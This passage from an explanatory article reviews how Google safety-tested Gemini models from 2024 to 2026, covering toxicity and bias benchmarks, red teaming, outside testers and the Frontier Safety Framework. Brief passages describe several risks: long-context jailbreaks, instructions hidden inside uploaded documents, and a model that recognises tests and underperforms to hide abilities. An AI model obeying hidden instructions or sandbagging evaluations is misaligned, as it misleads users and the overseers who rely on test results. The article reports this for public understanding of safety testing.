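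Even the wider releases had limits. Google's 13 October page was titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but Constantin described the people who got it as paying users. Consumers need a Google AI Ultra subscription to use Carbon, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. Developers paid from the first day of the wider release, at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Google planned to double on 1 December. Charging for access limits the number of users, but it doesn't screen out attackers who can pay.

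Google published its safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon more quickly than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October, the day Argon opened to paying users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, has sections on independent external testing, the subject Google had disclosed least about the year before.

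## What safety testing was done before the wider release?

Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for harmful output and bias before anyone outside the company could use it. Google also gave outside groups several weeks to look for faults in the February 2024 version.

Hassabis gave no safety results in the launch post. He wrote that Google had followed its AI Principles, taken the same approach as with Gemini 1.0, and developed new red-teaming techniques. Collins had called Gemini 1.0's evaluations the most comprehensive of any Google model. Google had not yet finished the tests for the long context window.

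### What the tests measured

A content-safety test measures how often a model produces material that its developer forbids. Google's rules for Gemini Ultra covered child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart et al., April 2024). Testers send the model prompts that might lead it to break a rule. People judge the replies, or if there are too many to read, a program trained to imitate human judgments does.

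Google's tests for representational harm included BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. A typical question describes an old man and a young man, then asks which of them is bad with technology. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. Google also showed Gemini photographs and asked questions such as how educated the person was, which people usually can't tell from an image.

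Red teaming is less predictable because the testers talk to the model and adapt to its replies. This lets them find faults that a fixed list of questions would miss. The work can be unpleasant, and Weidinger and colleagues describe limits on testers' hours and a right to opt out.

Google ran two kinds of safety tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Development evaluations showed the development team how the model was doing so that they could improve it. Assurance evaluations came before the decision to release and used prompts the team had not seen, because a team that knows the prompts can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A year later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been through both kinds of evaluation before its release.

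This was a sensible system, but Google both ran the tests and decided how to act on the results. Weidinger and colleagues do not give a score at which the company would have held a model back, though a published threshold would have been reassuring after Bard.

### RealToxicityPrompts

At the Gemini 1.0 launch, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was using Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of prompts from the Allen Institute for AI, to find problems during Gemini's training.

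Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 English sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut each sentence in half and gave a model the first half as a prompt to continue. A program called Perspective API then scored the continuation from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic.

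Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the roughly 77,000 harmless prompts and for 87 percent of the toxic ones.

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because the model had 25 chances to fail. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk p on each attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5

and p is about 2.7 percent. That is still far too high for a chatbot with millions of users.

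The researchers also tried to make GPT-2, an older and smaller model, less toxic. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation only slightly, from 48 to 43 percent. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23 percent, but none of their methods eliminated toxic continuations.

The scoring program tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. A developer who relied on the score alone could end up with a model that avoids talking about minorities. When the researchers scored 100 pieces of GPT-2's writing themselves, their ratings matched the program's about 80 percent of the time.

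Pichai and Hassabis promised more details of this work but gave no score for Gemini. Readers could learn very little about Gemini 1.5 Pro's new abilities even from a perfect score, because the prompts average about 12 tokens and the model's context window was more than 80,000 times as long.

### The risks of a long window

A longer context window makes a model more useful to people with bad intentions as well as good ones. Both programmers and attackers can give it a whole code repository and ask it to find bugs. A model that can process an hour-long lecture video can also process an hour of security footage, which someone might use to track a particular person.

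Long inputs also make it easier to get around a model's safety training. Gemini 1.5 Pro could learn to translate Kalamang from examples in its prompt, and a user could exploit the same ability by filling the prompt with examples of bad behavior for the model to copy. An attacker other than the user can hide instructions deep in a long document, where the person who uploads it is unlikely to notice them.

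Testing for all this takes a lot of computing because the result may depend on the length of the text and the position of the request, as in the needle-in-a-haystack tests. Trying each of 1,000 harmful requests at ten lengths and ten positions would take 100,000 runs, many of them with hundreds of thousands of tokens. A short-prompt test would take only 1,000 runs.

### The outside testers

Google described testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro by outside groups in the May 2024 version of its technical report. Hassabis did not mention this testing in the launch post. The groups came from universities, civil society and business, and Google chose them for their expertise in areas such as social harms, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They worked on a February version of the model for "a number of weeks", some full-time and others one to three days a week.

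The groups designed their own tests. Some questioned the model by hand and described what they found, while others wrote programs to attack it automatically and reported numerical results. They could turn down or switch off the safety filters, which let them test the model itself and not just the filters. But Google gave them only "black-box" access, so they could see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

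Google chose and paid the testing groups, which checked in regularly with its staff, and it published the account of their work. This made the testing less independent than an audit Google did not control, though payment is normal for skilled work and the check-ins could help Google fix faults quickly.

The outside groups' findings may not fully apply to the model that developers got in April and May, because Google kept changing it after February. The GDELT Project found that the model's behavior on identical material had shifted within two weeks.

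Readers also had trouble telling when Google had disclosed what. Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* complained that Google had a habit of adding material to papers on its own servers without labeling the new versions. Synthedia could see how much had changed in the Gemini 1.5 paper only because Google had also put the original in a public archive.

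### Testing by governments

Britain had recently set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most powerful models independently. Google DeepMind and other companies had agreed to share information about their own safety tests with the British and American governments. According to Kahn, Vinyals told reporters at the February briefing that Google was keeping these promises, but he did not say whether the British institute had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro or any other Gemini model.

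Weidinger and colleagues wrote in April that Google DeepMind had given the British and American institutes "overviews of our evaluation methodologies" and had supported their work. Sharing information is a much smaller commitment than allowing a test, and they did not write that either institute had tested a Gemini model. The American institute is unlikely to have done so, since according to Kahn its job was to set standards for companies to use in testing their own models.

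Google was not waiting for the governments' approval. Kahn pointed out that the British institute could not protect the public if companies released models faster than it could evaluate them. Citing the Financial Times, he also said that companies complained the institute was taking too long. Both complaints may have been fair, but a voluntary system gave neither side much power to change the other's pace.

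The British institute received some Gemini models before 2.5 Pro, but the launch coverage doesn't confirm that 1.5 Pro was one of them. Google told Time that it shared 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

### The image generator

On 22 February 2024, a week after the launch, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. Users who asked for historical scenes had received inaccurate images, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

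These pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate image model, not from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The chatbot itself still ran on Gemini 1.0. The two events were easy to confuse because the chatbot and the language models shared a name.

The chatbot's text also had problems. When one user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that it was "difficult to say definitively". *Context Is Everything*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Google's methods for aligning its models with prevailing social values inadequate.

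That criticism is partly justified for Gemini 1.5 Pro, since Hassabis had just written that Google tested it in the same way as the 1.0 models. Tests for representational harm usually check whether a generator produces stereotypes, such as making every doctor a white man. Google's generator had the opposite fault, so it would have scored well on a test that rewarded variety.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

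On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting dangerous abilities in its most powerful models. Gemini 1.5 Pro had gone into public preview more than five weeks earlier, so the published rules came too late to govern that release, though Google may already have been working from a draft.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers much rarer and worse harms than rude replies. Version 3.0, from September 2025, uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. For example, a model might reach one if it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Google tests its models for signs that they have reached such a level and is supposed to have protections planned by then.

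Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to Google. The critical levels are also partly guesswork. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical evidence. The estimates are still worth keeping, but finding that a model is below a critical level is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

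Google has revised the framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest version, 3.1, covers deliberate misuse, models that speed up AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also adds a second tier of capability levels for some of these risks.

Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's head of governance, said in 2024 that evaluation still needed more research and agreed best practices (Albergotti, 2024, *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations*). The company hoped to have AI models do much of the testing, but Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, thought it was too early to automate tests of models that handle video and sound. "We haven't matured the evaluation approach yet," she said. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which handles both, had by then been available to the public for seven weeks.

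Albergotti also quoted an objection from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought it was too early to worry about such dangers. He argued that engineers had made jet engines extremely reliable before airlines used them widely, and that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for human-level AI. His argument has held up poorly on cyberattacks, because two years later Gemini 4 Carbon could find real software flaws well enough that Google gave it to defenders first.

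### Testing in 2026

Google now tests for many more dangers and publishes much more about them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety summaries, lists the card for Gemini 4 Argon under the date the model opened to paying users. Google's separate safety report runs to more than 90 pages. Its sections on outside testing cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other sections cover how well the model's protections withstand attempts to break them.

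One section is about whether the model can recognize a test and deliberately do badly, a problem that Weidinger and colleagues did not discuss in 2024. A model that did this could hide a dangerous ability from every test in the report. Google also examined whether Argon was speeding up AI research. It found no significant speedup overall, although the model was automating some parts of the work.

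The index's most recent entry is from 5 November, and it has no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which vetted defenders were already using. Google may have added one at the wider release five days later. The index also has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a note, Google released that model only as an experiment.

In May 2026, Tulsee Doshi, a vice president of product at Google DeepMind, said that the company now tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (*Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust*, Fast Company Middle East, 2026). It also tests the safety of agents, which take actions for a user as well as answering questions.

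Doshi said there was always a trade-off between declining to answer, giving a nuanced answer and going too far. Toxicity scores don't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report claimed that the new models were dramatically more helpful than the 1.5 generation while keeping "robust" safety results.

Collins had called hallucination unsolved in 2023, and it still affected how Doshi worked. She told Fast Company that she had asked Spark, Gemini's personal agent, to collect performance figures for a presentation to Hassabis. She checked the numbers by hand before sending the presentation, and all of them were right.
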